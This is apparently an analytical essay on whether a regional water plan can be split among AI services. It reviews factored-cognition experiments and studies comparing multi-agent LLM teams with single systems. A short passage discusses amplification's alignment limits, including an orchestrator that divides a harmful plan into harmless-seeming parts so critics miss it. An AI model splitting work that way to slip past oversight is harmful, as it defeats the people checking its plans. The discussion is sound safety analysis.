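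Households seem to play the same part in the region's plan. They use the water, pay for it, vote on it and decide whether to move there. This suggests dividing the work differently from how a university would. One service would handle everything that depends on how households respond to bills and shortages, including demand, revenue, migration and votes. Other services would survey the pipes, search the records of farmers' rights and test the rock under the dam, and each would report a few figures.

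### Two specialists and one payoff

The harm from dividing a problem badly depends on how strongly its parts interact. The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed a theory of teams, whose members want the same outcome but have different information. A simple model of a two-member team can quantify the harm.

Let the hydrologist choose *a*₁, the amount by which to enlarge the reservoir beyond a standard plan, and let the financial analyst choose *a*₂, the amount by which to raise prices beyond it. Negative numbers mean a smaller reservoir or lower prices. The hydrologist learns *x*₁, how much better than expected the dam site is, and the analyst learns *x*₂, how much better than expected households would take a price rise. Both numbers average 0, have variance 1 and are independent. The region's payoff, compared with the standard plan, is

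2(*x*₁*a*₁ + *x*₂*a*₂) − *a*₁² − *a*₂² − 2*q**a*₁*a*₂.

The squared terms penalize large changes increasingly heavily. The last term is the interaction, and *q*, which lies between −1 and 1, sets its strength. When *q* is positive, each measure makes the other less worthwhile.

Suppose first that each specialist sees only one number. The hydrologist knows that the analyst's choice will average 0, so the hydrologist's best choice is *a*₁ = *x*₁. For the same reason, the analyst's best choice is *a*₂ = *x*₂. The payoff is then *x*₁² + *x*₂² − 2*qx*₁*x*₂, which averages 2.

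If each specialist sees both numbers, the best *a*₁ is *x*₁ − *q**a*₂ and the best *a*₂ is *x*₂ − *q**a*₁. Solving the two equations gives *a*₁ = (*x*₁ − *q**x*₂)/(1 − *q*²), with the matching formula for *a*₂, and an average payoff of 2/(1 − *q*²). Specialists who work alone therefore get a fraction 1 − *q*² of that payoff, which is 91% when *q* is 0.3 and 19% when *q* is 0.9.

To see where the loss comes from, suppose that *q* = 0.9 and both specialists get good news (*x*₁ = *x*₂ = 1). Working alone, each makes a change of 1, so the region pays for two measures that do much the same job, and the payoff is 0.2. If they shared information, each would make a change of about 0.53, and the payoff would be about 1.05.

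However, specialists can share information without being combined into one mind. In this model, each could send the other a single number, decide separately, and lose nothing. If a report conveys only a share *r* of the variance in each number, the reported part yields as much as shared information would, the unreported part yields as much as working alone, and the specialists capture a share 1 − (1 − *r*)*q*².

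| Strength of interaction, *q* | No report | Report conveys half | Report conveys 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91% | 96% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 88% | 95% |
| 0.7 | 51% | 76% | 90% |
| 0.9 | 19% | 60% | 84% |

Drexler's claim that links between fields are sparse means that *q* is close to zero for most pairs of fields. Ngo claims that *r* is low for high-level ideas, because people cannot write down what the other service needs to know or design a channel for it. Both could be right. A collection of services does badly only where *q* is large and *r* is small.

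Weak links add up when every specialist is linked to every other. If *n* specialists all interact with the same positive *q*, they produce a value of *n* working alone and (*n* − 1)/(1 − *q*) + 1/(1 + (*n* − 1)*q*) when they share everything. At *q* = 0.3, five specialists working alone capture 81% of the value they would produce by sharing everything, compared with 91% for two, and the percentage falls towards 70% as the number of specialists grows.

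### How strong is the interaction in the water plan?

For the reservoir and the price rise, *q* depends mainly on how badly the region would suffer if the total were wrong. Both measures close the same gap between supply and demand. Suppose the harm from missing the right total is *P* times the square of the miss, and the cost of each measure is *C* times the square of its size. Expanding the sum gives a coefficient of *P* + *C* on the square of each measure and 2*P* on their product, so after rescaling, *q* = *P*/(*P* + *C*). If *P* is nine times *C*, *q* is 0.9. It falls to 0.3 only if *P* is less than half of *C*. A region that could buy emergency water from a neighbour might have a *P* that low, but an isolated region in a dry climate would not. The regions that most need a good plan would therefore also lose the most from dividing the work badly.

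Other pairs of choices have very different values of *q*. The model of pump and the compensation for flooded farms hardly interact, so *q* is close to zero. Household meters and higher prices strengthen each other, because meters let people save money by using less, so *q* is negative. The loss depends only on *q*², so it is the same as for a positive *q* of that size.

Some of the model's simplifications affect how far to trust these shares. Its specialists know *q*, so they know they should talk to each other. Fodor's difficulty arises earlier, when nobody has noticed that two fields are connected, and a specialist who could write a perfect report would not know to write it. The model also assumes a smooth payoff, whereas a court ruling or a lost council vote can make a whole plan worthless. A small error in a report might then ruin the plan or make no difference.

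The model's specialists also share the same goal. A lawyer for the farmers and an engineer who hopes to build a dam might slant their reports, and the formula for *r* does not account for that.

The remaining simplification behind the figure of 2/(1 − *q*²) is that whoever sees everything uses it perfectly, which favours critics of the services model. A person reading five long reports overlooks things, and a large model with all five in its context may too. If the model captured only 80% of the ideal payoff, the two specialists with good reports would do better even at *q* = 0.9, where they capture 84%.

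## What have experiments on splitting problems into small pieces found?

Researchers have split problems into pieces and given each worker one piece to test how much is lost by dividing the problem. This research programme, called factored cognition, hypothesises that people or models can solve complex thinking tasks by repeatedly splitting them into self-contained subtasks, which a worker can do without knowing the wider problem. For example, someone with a self-contained piece of a physics problem needn't know that the problem is about physics.

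The indivisibility objection would be wrong if the hypothesis held for problems like the water plan. If the hypothesis failed, the region could still commission its plan from one system with broad knowledge. An experiment's relevance to the water plan depends mostly on whether anyone knew beforehand how to split the problem and on how strongly the pieces affected one another.

### Amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) used recursive splitting to train AI systems. The method is meant for tasks such as setting economic policy, where no person can demonstrate or reliably judge a good answer and the long-run results arrive too slowly to learn from.

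Their method starts with a person, *H*, and a model, *X*. *H* receives a question and asks *X* a fixed number of subquestions, reading each reply before thinking of the next. *H* then writes the answer. Developers train *X* to predict the answers that *H* and *X* produce together, and *H* repeats the process with the improved *X*. At first *X* answers at random, so *H* can only handle questions that need no help. Once *X* has learned to copy those answers, *H* can use them to answer slightly harder questions. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls this version, in which the model only imitates the pair, imitative amplification.

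If all goes well, the final model approximates a large team of copies of *H*. With five subquestions per question and six levels below the first, the team would have 19,531 members.

Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five small algorithmic tasks. In one, the model must find where an item ends up after the same shuffle of up to 64 items is repeated many times. To find its position after 20 shuffles, *H* can ask where it is after ten, then where an item starting there would be after ten more. A hand-written program played *H*. The model learned the tasks almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

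The second subquestion about the shuffle depends on the answer to the first, but only through the position of one item, and the program's designers knew this in advance. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments provide no evidence on whether people can split up interesting real problems.

Their realistic example, which is close to the water plan, compares two designs for a city's transit system. *H* asks about usefulness, cost and risks, and each of these splits further. Usefulness includes a forecast of how many people will use the system, and cost includes construction and maintenance. But usage depends on fares, and fares depend on cost. Because the subquestions come one after another, *H* can ask about usage again once the costs are known. However, *H* has to notice that the second question is necessary, and may have to ask many times. Suppose the hydrologist and the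 financial analyst with interaction *q* each report only a preferred choice, and *H* carries the reports back and forth. Each round trip multiplies the remaining error by *q*², so two round trips cut it to under 1% when *q* is 0.3, but it takes 22 when *q* is 0.9.

Christiano and colleagues reply that splitting only has to help a little. If ten copies working together do 10% better than one, the developers have something to train on. They concede that solving the pieces of an interesting problem independently can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole, and they expect *X* may learn to consider it as a whole. The tree of subquestions exists only to produce training data. The region could therefore end up with a bounded service whose reasoning has no readable parts, even though its developers used splitting to build it.

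### Ten minutes at a time

*Solving Math Problems by Relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes an experiment that ran from September to November 2018. Volunteers worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website whose problems need both mathematics and code. Nobody divided the problems into pieces for them in advance. Each player had ten minutes with a shared document and a code editor, then passed both to someone new to the problem. One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

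The 103 volunteers worked for a total of 48 hours, starting 40 problems and solving four. They spent an average of 72 minutes on each problem, which is within the range for one person. This comparison is rough, because the volunteers spread their time unevenly and only 25 problems had chains of more than five people. The volunteers were also new to working this way, and Goldhaber and Evans ran no controlled comparison with solo work.

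The longest chain had 41 players, who spent nearly seven hours on one problem without solving it, probably in part because one wrong line of code survived to the end. Finding such an error often requires understanding both the problem and the program, and each player's ten-minute turn was too short for that. One player recalled making the most progress when someone had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime, which requires no knowledge of the full puzzle. At other times the player opened a ten-page document with no clear next step, and reading it used up the turn.

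The water authority would depend on a similar handover if it commissioned a new planning run after each drought. An AI system can read ten pages much faster than a person, but it could still carry over an error if the old plan's files contained no sign of it.

### Checking an argument in pieces

A client who can't produce a plan might still be able to check one in pieces. Ought, a non-profit that studied factored cognition, tested this kind of checking in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020). An expert read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then supported the claim, true or not, with subclaims and quotations from the review. A second expert, who had also read the whole review, added quotations that undermined the case. Each judge saw one step, such as a single subclaim with its quotations.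 The method accepted a claim only if the judges found every step likely to be valid.

Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With two levels of support, the method accepted 10 of 24 true claims and one of 25 false ones, an accuracy of 69%. Rejecting every claim would have scored 51%. Ought chose the settings for combining judgments after seeing the data, and another setting lowered accuracy to 59%. Arguments with one level of support, which have only a single step to judge, reached 65%, so the experiment didn't show that splitting further helped.

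The errors are more useful than the scores. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The quotations supporting it called them "kids" and "brats", but the reviewer meant that they were immature adults. Remarks scattered through the review made this clear, including one that a member of the group was a college graduate, but they were hard to fit into a 200-character quotation. In another review, a paragraph about a woman's run of bad luck conveyed approval of the film, although no single sentence in it indicated much about the film's quality. In both reviews, the meaning of each passage depended on the others, which is a small example of what the indivisibility objection predicts.

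Ought expected larger trees of subclaims to capture such nuances, but larger trees also give judges more chances to reject a true claim. The two-level trees averaged 4.2 steps. If judges pass each valid step independently with probability *p*, they accept a true claim with probability *p*^4.2, so accepting 10 of 24 true claims implies that *p* is about 0.81. A five-level tree that branched at the same rate would have about 152 steps. Smaller steps should be easier to judge, but judges would have to pass 99.4% of valid steps to accept the same share of true claims.

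Relaxing the standard for each step would make it easier to hide a flaw. A false conclusion may need only one bad step among the 152, and an auditor who examined ten at random would find it about 7% of the time. A rival planner who knew where the flaw was could lead the auditor to it in five checks by pointing out the right branch at each level. The rival can't do this if the flaw comes from many slightly doubtful steps or if nobody knows where it is.

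### A synthesis that nobody oversaw

Crowd workers have had more success at writing a synthesis than Ought's judges had at checking an argument. In *The Knowledge Accelerator*, Hahn, Chang and colleagues (2016) tried to build a big picture entirely from small contributions by people who each saw only part of it. Workers hired online found web pages that might answer a question, clipped useful passages, grouped them by topic and helped assemble an article. According to *Crowd-augmented cognition* (2016), a US National Science Foundation account, each task took five to ten minutes and paid a dollar.

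Software did the work an editor usually does. To sort the clips, workers first identified meaningful categories and gave examples. A program used these to sort most of the clips, and workers then dealt with the ones it had sorted badly. The article's outline came from the clips, so nobody had to choose it before the research began.

The researchers tested the system on 11 questions, including how to unclog a drain and what to do about a yellow light on a games console. *Big Thinking in Small Pieces* (Spice, 2016) reports that paid reviewers rated the system's articles significantly higher than comparison web pages, including Google's top five results. Campus Technology's *Research Project Mixes Humans and Machines for Better Crowdsourcing* (2016) lists two exceptions, both about travel. Each article cost about $100. If all of that went to $1 tasks, it paid for between eight and 17 hours of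 work.

This shows that a synthesis can have a coherent structure even if no worker sees all of it. But the parts of an answer about drains hardly affect one another, unlike the parts of a water plan. Advice about plungers remains good whatever the article says about other tools. The reviewers were also crowd workers who judged how useful the articles were, not whether the advice was correct.

Mysteries are a better test of interaction, because one clue may mean nothing until another turns up. North's *CrowdIA* describes a platform that divides the evidence into "context slices" and sends crowd workers through a fixed series of steps. *Dropping the Baton* (Li, Manns and colleagues, 2019), a related study of errors in such a pipeline, found that workers' performance depended on how much material they received and how good it was. It suggested adding a path from the top of the pipeline back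 down, so that later findings could refine earlier analyses. The coordinator in the transit example needs such a path when it asks about usage a second time.

### A million correct moves

Language models have made it possible to split problems into far more pieces. In an early test, the research group EleutherAI gave nested arithmetic problems to GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020. When the model had to answer directly, it got 15% of problems right with one level of nesting, 4% with two and 2% with three. When it worked out one part at a time, it got 66%, 39% and 17%. Splitting helped at every level, but accuracy still fell quickly as nesting increased because one wrong step was enough to make the final answer wrong.

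Meyerson and colleagues (2025) avoided this decline on the Tower of Hanoi in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. The puzzle involves moving a stack of disks between three pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one, and the shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Leading models could usually solve it with up to five or six disks, after which their success rate fell to zero. Their system solved it with 20 disks.

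If a model makes errors independently at a rate of ε per move, its chance of making *N* moves without an error is (1 − ε)^*N*. A long run is therefore likely to be flawless only if ε is very small.

| Disks | Moves | Error rate that gives a 50% chance of a flawless run |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 1 in 45 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 1 in 1,500 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 1 in 1.5 million |

Voting can lower the error rate enough to make long flawless runs possible. If a model errs on 1% of moves and the errors are independent, the majority of seven attempts at the same move is wrong about once in three million moves. The chance of a flawless run with 20 disks is then about 70%.

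Voting works here because each move has one right answer, so correct attempts agree exactly. But seven copies of a model forecasting whether voters will accept a price rise might all overlook the same court case, and a vote among the copies wouldn't reveal the omission.

Hanoi also makes it unusually easy to hand work over. The positions of 20 disks fit in 32 bits and are all the next worker needs, however many moves came before. *LEAD* (2026) uses an extreme form of this as a baseline on Hanoi and on a puzzle with sliding checkers. The model receives only the current position and returns one move and the new position, so a long history can't confuse it. But if one worker records a position wrongly, the next has no history to check it against. The relay players had a similar problem when they inherited a faulty line of code.

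Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that optimal algorithms for the puzzle already exist and that one could write a program to solve it. Their result is good evidence that a long task can be done reliably once someone knows how to divide it. But it provides little evidence about how to find the division, which is most of the difficulty in the water plan.

### Models that choose their own split

Recursive language models have to work out how to divide a problem themselves. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) describes a method that stores a long input as a variable in a Python session, outside the model's context. The model writes code to search the input and split it, sends pieces to further model calls with questions, and combines the replies.

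Researchers split problems into pieces because models become less accurate as their context grows. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) cites a finding that GPT-5-mini outperformed the larger GPT-5 on difficult long-context benchmarks and cost less per query. GPT-5-mini worked recursively on pieces of the input, while GPT-5 had the whole input at once. Both models date from 2025, so the size of the advantage may have changed since. The result still supports the suspicion that a single system given every report won't use them all perfectly.

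*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) later formalised the idea by defining a model that can pause, open a new context for a subproblem, and receive back only the answer. The working for the subproblem is discarded, so the total reasoning can be far longer than any one context could hold. If each context made ten such calls, six levels of calls would produce more than a million contexts.

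*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) treats this as one case of a general rule about what a model can see. A function Π takes the full record of the work, **x**, and returns the part the model sees. Applying Π a second time changes nothing, so Π(Π(**x**)) = Π(**x**). Π can keep only the most recent text, search for relevant passages, or write a summary.

The indivisibility objection is that no practical Π keeps everything that matters to the water plan. Suppose a subproblem returns only a recommended reservoir size. The main context then doesn't show that the recommendation assumed fast population growth. The system could open another context to check, but only if something in the main context suggested that population mattered.

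The model chooses the split while it works, so these systems face the problem that Hanoi avoids. But many tasks with long documents are easy in another way, because they involve finding or counting things and each piece contributes separately. A contract in which a definition on page 5 changes the meaning of a clause on page 400 would be harder, because the model would have to realise that the piece containing page 400 also needs the definition.

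### Yudkowsky's challenge

In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote that he could see no "consistent simultaneous setting of the variables" under which the whole amplification scheme worked. Christiano's answers seemed to him to settle one difficulty while making others worse. The experiments give some support to this. Smaller pieces are easier to check but leave more work for whoever combines them, and Ought's judges struggled with both checking and combining.

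Yudkowsky also argued that a system made entirely of aligned parts need not be aligned. In the version of the text on MIRI's website, his example is a group of well-meaning workers who together carry out Hessian-free optimisation, a technique for training neural networks. None of them understands the technique, so none can tell whether the whole system is using it for good or evil. He wanted Christiano to state a narrower assumption that was true and could support the scheme.

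This objection applies to services too. An orchestrator could divide a harmful plan among components that each do something harmless on its own. Drexler's model partly accounts for this by including separate critics and human judges, but they would help only if some critic could understand the whole plan, so the checking stage has the same integration problem.

Christiano offered AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, as a model of amplification. A search procedure improves on a neural network's choices, and the network then learns to imitate the improved choices. Yudkowsky replied that people understand the search procedure but have no comparable procedure for making economic policy. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge part of this difference in their paper, noting that a game-playing system learns from an external objective, whereas amplification has no standard beyond the way a person combines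 the subanswers.

Their general defence is that human organisations often do much better than individuals, and that copies of a model should be easier to coordinate than people because each can work only on the question it receives, without office politics. Someone commenting on the relay experiment argued that each unit only has to put all its effort into its question and pass messages in plain English that the operator can read. It doesn't have to be wise or share the operator's values. This would stop a component from pursuing a hidden aim, but it wouldn't solve the problem in the Hessian-free example, since an operator could read every message and still not understand what they meant together.

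The experiments with people can't settle whether alignment schemes based on factored cognition would work, a question a reader raised after Evans posted a summary of Ought's results. Amplification would use trees with thousands of workers, so a four-step argument or a chain of 41 volunteers is too small to refute it, and successes at that scale do little to confirm it. The relay players did have to find their own way to split problems whose parts interacted, and they solved four of 40.

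## Do teams of AI systems match a single system when the parts interact?

AI companies now sell products in which one language model divides a job among several others. Researchers have compared these teams with a single system doing the same job. These comparisons test the indivisibility objection more directly than the experiments with volunteers did, because the team and the single system use the same models and differ mainly in how the work is divided.

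### An orchestrator and its sub-agents

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a typical design. A lead agent, or orchestrator, works out a strategy for answering a question and saves its plan in a separate store, because the system cuts off any context beyond 200,000 tokens (a token is a short word or part of a longer one). The lead agent then writes a brief for each sub-agent, a model that does one part of the job. A good brief gives an objective, a format for the answer, advice on tools and sources, and the limits of the task.

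Three to five sub-agents usually start at the same time. Each searches in its own context and returns only its findings, so the lead agent never sees most of what they read. If the findings aren't enough, the lead agent requests more searches. It then combines the findings, and a separate agent adds the citations. While the sub-agents work, they can't coordinate with one another and the lead agent can't redirect them. The run ends when the user gets the report, so the whole team fits the definition of an AI service.

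### Where a water plan could come apart

If the region gave its thirty-year plan to such a team, the lead agent's instructions to its sub-agents could be too vague. Anthropic's early lead agents wrote instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". In one case, a sub-agent studied the 2021 shortage of chips for cars while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025. A lead agent that asked for research on drought might get a history of the last drought, two nearly identical climate projections and nothing about groundwater.

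Longer briefs help, but no brief settles every choice. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) describes two sub-agents building a copy of the game Flappy Bird. Even if both know the whole task, one may draw the background in a different style from the other's bird, because neither can see the other's work. In the water plan, the hydrology sub-agent might size the reservoir for the worst drought in 50 years while the finance sub-agent prices emergency water for the worst in 20. Either choice is reasonable, and neither sub-agent would have much reason to mention it.

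A summary can also lose the detail that links two fields. Suppose the legal sub-agent reads hundreds of pages and reports that farmers may sell their water rights, but leaves out that each sale takes 18 months to approve. The delay matters only if the plan relies on buying water during a drought, and the legal sub-agent has no information about whether it does.

Results that are accurate on their own can still be incompatible when the lead agent merges them. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) gives a software example in which one agent writes a function that returns a list, and another writes code that expects a dictionary, a different way of storing data. The two pieces merge without any warning and then fail to work together. Similarly, the region's demand forecast might be a daily average over the year, while the pumps have to cope with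 the hottest day. Both figures are in litres per day, so the mismatch could go unnoticed.

### How often do teams fail this way?

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,642 records of AI teams working on coding, mathematics and general tasks. Six experts read about 150 of the records to develop a list of 14 kinds of failure, and a language model then labelled the full set. The seven team designs in the study failed on 41% to 86.7% of their tasks.

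About 44% of the labelled failures came from system design. These included repeating steps (15.7%), not recognising that the task was finished (12.4%) and ignoring the task's requirements (11.8%). Another 32% came from misalignment between agents. The remaining 24% came from ending the task too early or checking the result incorrectly, incompletely or not at all.

A single system can also repeat steps or stop too early. Three kinds of failure most clearly involve information not passing between agents, and together they make up less than a tenth of the total. They are acting on a wrong assumption instead of asking (6.8%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%) and withholding something important (0.85%). In one example of withholding, a sub-agent had the required username format but didn't pass it to its supervisor, and the supervisor didn't ask for it, so every login failed.

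That tenth may be an underestimate, because the labels describe symptoms rather than causes. Cemri and colleagues note that a fact may be missing because one agent withheld it, another ignored it or a third lost track of it. They also didn't run a single system on the same tasks, so their figures can't show how many of the failures came from dividing the work.

*The Collaboration Tax* (2026) reports many more communication failures on puzzles that require agents to communicate. It sorts descriptions of failed teamwork into 16 themes, many of which concern assumptions that nobody confirmed. In 109 descriptions, agents moved in a spatial puzzle without confirming its layout, and in 78, they gave incomplete information. Such failures are hard to judge, however. Four experts who assessed whether agents had established common ground reached an agreement score of only 0.398, where 1 would be perfect.

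Training can slightly improve how well the systems in a team share information. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) reports that training reduced the share of conversations with a coordination failure from 67.8% to 62.0%. The models were small, so larger ones might benefit more or need the training less. Cemri and colleagues got a larger gain by changing a team's design. They added a check against the overall objective to ChatDev, a team that imitates a software company, and reported a 15.6% improvement in task success.

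### One system against four kinds of team

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single system with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. In the simplest team, the members work alone and a final step joins their answers. In a centralised team, an orchestrator directs the members and checks their work. In a decentralised team, the members debate as equals. A hybrid team has an orchestrator but lets members talk to one another. All designs used the same instructions and tools, and the study covered 260 combinations of model, design and task.

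| Task | Single system's score | Best team's score | Change with best team | Change with worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 34.7% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Common office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
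| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

The table slightly overstates how well teams do, because it shows only the best of four team designs, chosen after the results were known. The small differences may also be noise. For software and command-line tasks, Kim and colleagues used only 20 problems per combination, which gives a typical margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

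The two extremes are more informative. In financial analysis, one member of a centralised team read regulatory news, another read company filings and a third assessed the effects on operations. A single system went through similar sources one after another and covered less. In Minecraft, a single system looked up a recipe, placed six blocks and finished. A team assigned the recipe to one member, the crafting to another and the inventory to a third, although everyone could already see the inventory.

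Kim and colleagues attribute the Minecraft losses to steps that depend on one another. Each member uses up its tokens tracking the situation, and exchanging messages leaves even fewer for reasoning. But the example task also has almost nothing to divide. The water plan is both large and tightly linked, whereas financial analysis is large but fairly loosely linked and the Minecraft tasks are tightly linked but small.

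They also counted "context omissions", where a system fails to use an earlier fact or relationship that the current step needs. If the indivisibility objection were right, we would expect teams to make this error. The baseline rate was 15.8% to 25.2%, but a centralised team reduced it to 8.3%, while adding coordination failures of only 1.8%. An orchestrator that cross-checks reports can apparently catch connections that a system working alone misses.

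Their paper proposes a rule that teams stop helping once a single system succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks, which would mean that better models make teams less useful. The evidence for this rule is weaker than the paper suggests. Their statistical model expresses the rule as an interaction between the single system's score and the number of agents, and this interaction is no longer statistically significant after correcting for having only six sets of tasks. The finding that systems in general score higher on tasks where the single system scores higher is still significant after the correction, but it is a different claim.

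### Equal budgets

The financial result may also be partly due to extra computing. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) points out that Kim and colleagues matched the maximum number of iterations and the average number of reasoning tokens, about 4,800 per trial, but described no cap to stop an individual run from exceeding its share. Centralised teams took 27.7 turns on average, compared with 7.2 for a single system. The newer study caps each run and counts every token the members generate, including messages to each other.

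In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) set equal limits on reasoning tokens and gave a theoretical argument for expecting a single system to win. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything in the single system's context, and *M* the messages that a team produces from *C*. A single system could write the same messages itself and then answer from them as the team would, so the lowest possible chance of error from *C* can't exceed that from *M*. This is a case of the data processing inequality, *I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*), where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another.

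The proof is correct, but it assumes ideal readers and a *C* that fits into one context. A real model may overlook part of *C*. The single system's advantage also disappears if the messages keep everything in *C* that is relevant to the answer, which corresponds to a perfect report (*r* = 1) in the model of the hydrologist and the financial analyst.

For the experiment, Tran and Kiela used questions that require several linked facts and tested models from three families. These are their average scores with two budgets:

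| Design | What each worker does | 1,000 reasoning tokens | 10,000 reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single system | Everything | 41.8% | 42.6% |
| Debate | Answers the whole question, then criticises the other answer | 38.8% | 42.0% |
| Roles | Studies the whole question in a role, such as sceptic | 38.1% | 42.3% |
| Ensemble | Answers the whole question independently | 33.3% | 42.0% |
| Parallel subtasks | Solves one subproblem | 36.9% | 39.9% |
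| Sequence | Does one step and passes on the result | 37.9% | 38.7% |

With the larger budget, the designs in which every worker considers the whole question nearly matched the single system. The two designs that divide the question stayed about three to four points behind. This suggests that dividing a question lowers scores modestly, at least when the question is short enough to fit easily in one context.

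Dividing the question sometimes helped. With one of the models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a budget of 1,000 tokens, only the single system was right on 124 questions, and only the sequential team was right on 72. The team considered about twice as many names and places, which sometimes led it to an answer the single system had missed and sometimes led it away from the question.

Tran and Kiela then corrupted the context by replacing some of its tokens with random ones. The single system still did better when 30% were replaced, the two were close at 50%, and the sequential team was clearly better at 70%. Irrelevant sentences on the same topic didn't put the team ahead. The experiment didn't test the region's likely problem, an archive too long to read in one go.

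A team also uses tokens to communicate. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) counts a message of *m* tokens as about 2*m* tokens of use, because one agent writes it and another reads it. If a job passes through *L* handovers and each worker uses *x* tokens for thinking, the total is about (*L* + 1)*x* + 2*mL*. With five handovers and 10,000 tokens of thinking per worker, the total is 70,000 tokens if messages are 1,000 tokens long and 160,000 if they are 10,000 tokens long. Longer messages preserve more of the links between fields, but they leave less of a fixed token budget for working out what those links imply.

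### Two agents, one program

Software provides a better test of interaction, because several programmers often change the same program's code. *CooperBench* (2026) contains over 600 tasks from 12 software libraries. In each task, two agents build different features that can conflict if the agents don't coordinate. On average, success rates were 30% lower when two agents worked together than when one agent built both features. The gap appeared at every level of difficulty. The agents rarely divided up roles or negotiated over resources.

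These results fit the two-specialist model quite well. The features interact, and one agent sees both, while two agents have to communicate to get the same benefit. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) treats the same kind of failure as a problem of stale information, since each agent works without the other's latest changes. It collects pieces of code that merge cleanly as text, runs hidden tests on the merged code, and compares agents working this way with agents that can see the finished changes.

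Adding more agents also has a limit. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that when teams developed applications, tokens per agent were lowest at about eight agents and rose after that. Kim and colleagues put the limit lower. They estimate that with a fixed total budget, each agent has too little left for reasoning once the team grows beyond three or four.

### What two firms advised

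Two firms that build such systems published their advice a day apart in June 2025, each describing products it sells. Cognition, where Yan works, makes the coding agent Devin.

| | Anthropic | Cognition |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Research on the web and in the user's files | Writing software |
| Advice | Use a team for broad searches in many independent directions | Use one agent that works in sequence |
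| Main reason | Separate contexts let the system spend more tokens on a question | Agents in separate contexts make conflicting decisions |
| Exception | Work in which agents must share a context or depend heavily on one another | Sub-agents that only answer a well-defined question |

Anthropic and Yan disagreed less than their headlines suggest, since each allowed exceptions. Anthropic wrote that most coding involves fewer truly parallel tasks than research does. Yan approved of sub-agents that investigate a question and report back, because this keeps their searches from filling up the main agent's context.

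Anthropic reported that a team led by its Claude Opus 4 model outperformed a single Opus 4 by 90.2% on an internal research test. For example, the team found the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500 by dividing up the companies, while the single system failed. But Anthropic also reported that its agents use about four times as many tokens as a chat and its teams about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as one agent. It concluded that teams work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem". The 90.2% gain therefore reflects the extra tokens at least as much as the division of work.

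Cognition later revised its advice. In *Multi-Agents*, Yan (2026) writes that teams now work in practice if only one agent makes changes and the others contribute information or criticism. He still sees little adoption of teams in which several agents write in parallel. He notes that well-known demonstrations in which many agents built a web browser or a compiler had a simple test of success, which most software lacks.

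One of Cognition's successful designs pairs the agent that writes code with a separate reviewer. The reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each set of proposed changes, about 58% of them severe. Yan found that the pairing worked best when the two agents shared no context beforehand. The reviewer starts with a short context and can question instructions that the writer accepted. The writer then uses its knowledge of the user's wishes to decide which criticisms to act on.

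Cognition had more difficulty with a small model that could consult a larger one. The small model often failed to identify when it needed help or what to ask about. This is a practical version of Fodor's problem that any fact may turn out to be relevant. The best simple fix was to send the larger model the entire context. The firm also lets a managing agent assign work to others, but Yan reports that agents wrongly assumed the others had the same information. He lists one problem as unsolved, which is how an agent can pass on a discovery that should change what the others are doing. The region's lawyer would face this problem after finding a court case that makes the hydrologist's reservoir illegal.

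### Shared context or lasting goals?

Teams do best when there is a lot to read and one member's findings rarely change what another should do. They do worst on small jobs and on jobs where several members make interdependent choices at the same time. Most of these studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may coordinate better, but the pattern is similar across research questions and software, and in the firms' own accounts.

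The water plan contains both kinds of work. Sub-agents could search court records, inspect data on leaking pipes and collect population figures in parallel, because few of these facts depend on the plan. One system could then use all the findings to make the linked choices about the reservoir, prices and water rights. Reviewers that took no part in the planning could check the draft for faults. This arrangement is close to Drexler's open agency model, and Cognition's experience gives some reason to think that independent reviewers would be useful.

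A single system can outperform a team without having persistent goals. In the comparisons, both received a task, returned a result and stopped, so longer-lasting goals can't explain why the single system did better. It differed in having access to all the material and to its own earlier decisions. When Tran and Kiela damaged that material badly enough, the single system's advantage disappeared, although the task and its objective stayed the same.

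A single system keeps to its choices more reliably than a team does. If it decides to plan for the worst drought in 50 years, it can use the same drought for both the reservoir and the emergency supplies. The decision is only a record in its context, not a commitment to a goal, and a later run could read that record from a file.

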